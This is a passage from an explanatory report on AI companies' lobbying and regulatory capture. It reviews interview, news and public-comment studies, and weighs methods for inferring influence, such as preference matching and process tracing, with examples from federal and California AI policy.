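| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that need the company's computing power |
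| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing critics outside the industry as outdated |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored content or hosting events with news outlets |

The example about China is the competitive-advantage argument. Wei and colleagues, citing one interviewee and a news article, report that companies regularly made this argument in conversations with policymakers. Its use in lobbying doesn't make it false, and an official might find it persuasive because it is true.

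Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. The interviewees were therefore less worried about the kind of regulatory capture that Sacks later accused Anthropic of attempting, but they spoke more than two years before Anthropic proposed the rules he objected to.

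Most of them also did not think that AI policy in the United States had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it had. Their definition of capture requires both industry influence and an outcome against the public interest, and their interviewees named 14 different goals that regulation might serve. People who prioritize innovation and people who prioritize preventing harm could therefore agree on what a lobbyist did but disagree about whether it was capture.

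The table shows how many interviews each channel came up in, not how much influence it had. The researchers gave interviewees a list to respond to, and the sample was not random. Interviewees called donations important in only four interviews, but these took place before the AI industry's super PACs existed.

Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, this would matter a great deal for judging the companies' 2026 proposals, but the paper cites two news reports as evidence, not a systematic comparison. A proper test would compare each company's public statements with its private requests on the same bill, and include companies whose positions were consistent.

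### News reports and public comments

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, checked it against 25 news articles, and applied it to 75 Reuters articles. They identified 249 instances across the 100 articles. The most common kinds were attempts to frame the debate, and violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and other laws. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

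Birhane and colleagues found that arguments about innovation and national interest are common in reporting on the industry, but did not show that these arguments changed any policy. They acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, although they call its extent an emergency. Their results depend on what journalists chose to cover, so a private call that nobody leaked would not be counted.

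Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined comments that companies and others sent to federal agencies about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short submissions, copies from mass campaigns and other unsuitable files. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested its accuracy on comments they had annotated by hand.

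One study examined whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, a problem called information capture. It found little support for the idea that public comments alone have this effect. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but that share did not differ reliably from other groups'.

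Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as individual companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which associations make the legal case and companies rely on less formal sources. A researcher who read only the companies' own comments would miss part of the industry's argument.

Citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer can describe an unpublished test of its own model without citing anything, and an agency may value that more than ten journal articles. Tran and colleagues also did not compare the comments with the agencies' final decisions. They point out that industry has large advantages in other channels, including lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. For example, companies gave officials extensive private comments on Trump's order on voluntary review, which never went through public comment.

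### How researchers infer influence

A common way to estimate a group's influence is to compare what it wanted with what it got. The draft of Trump's order allowed up to 90 days for review, industry officials asked for 14, and the signed order allows 30. The industry wanted the window cut by 76 days and got a cut of 60, so by this measure it got 79% of what it asked for.

That number assumes the companies wanted 14 days. If they preferred no window at all, they got 67% of what they wanted (60 of 90 days). If they were content with 30 and asked for 14 as a bargaining position, they got everything they wanted. A company that asks only for what it expects to get will also score well, even if it has little influence. For example, a researcher who treated Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53 as its preference would record a nearly complete success and overlook the liability rule Anthropic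 had wanted a year earlier.

Even a sincere request can match the outcome by coincidence. Trump might have shortened the window because he dislikes regulation, or because officials decided that 30 days was enough to test a model. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that a match between a rule and one group's preferences is not enough to establish capture.

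The comparison can also miss influence that leaves the text unchanged. More than 60 of Trump's supporters had asked him to require government approval of powerful models. If industry pressure stopped him from agreeing, it had a large effect, but the comparison would not show it.

Process tracing looks for evidence of each step between a request and a decision. A researcher asks who received the request and when, what they did next, and whether they had already made up their mind. Timing can rule out some explanations. For example, if the Washington Post's chronology is right, the calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg came too late to cause the cancellation in May.

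Process tracing depends heavily on witnesses, who may have reasons to mislead. Lobbyists want clients to believe that they succeeded, and officials usually want to appear independent. The method also works poorly when several causes were each strong enough to produce the outcome. Even a complete record of Gavin Newsom's meetings, for instance, might not show whether companies or members of Congress persuaded him to veto SB 1047.

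Researchers can also compare successive drafts with the letters that officials received between them, which is often the best way to check a lobbyist's claims. This comparison showed, for instance, that Sacks's call to Trump did not produce the clause against mandatory licensing. But researchers can't use it to detect changes that officials made before the first draft leaked. They also can't tell whose letter led to a change when several groups asked for the same one, as happened with SB 1047's perjury clause.

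Researchers still need to compare texts even when officials explain their decisions. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court, so counting citations would overstate those groups' influence.

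### When lobbying tends to succeed

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009), the best-known general study of lobbying in Washington, found that money was a poor predictor of who would win. It followed 98 randomly chosen issues at the end of Bill Clinton's presidency and the start of George W. Bush's. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage, and on most issues policy had not changed after four years. When it did change, it usually changed substantially.

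Money predicted so little partly because rich and poor groups often lobbied on the same side, and partly because existing policy already reflected earlier contests, which wealthy interests may have won. Those interests may now be defending rules that their money helped create, so a weak link between spending and new decisions does not mean that money has no influence.

Tran and colleagues recount that early studies of agency rules found little evidence that business comments had disproportionate influence. Later studies with more data, by Susan Webb Yackee and others, found that agencies responded to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses had more influence than other groups. Computational studies of large collections of comments have found at best weak associations between commenters' requests and final rules. These studies use different methods from the earlier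 ones, and large collections include many requests that no agency would seriously consider.

Baumgartner's finding fits Congress's record on AI fairly well. Companies that opposed federal licensing only needed Congress to do nothing. Companies that wanted to override state AI laws in 2025 had the harder task of assembling a majority for a new law. Anthropic and OpenAI took on the same task when they asked for binding rules in 2026.

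A president can change policy by executive order without assembling a majority in Congress. That makes the status quo easier to overturn, and a single adviser's call can matter much more than it would for legislation. Such a call costs almost nothing, so a researcher who looked only at lobbying expenditure would probably miss it.
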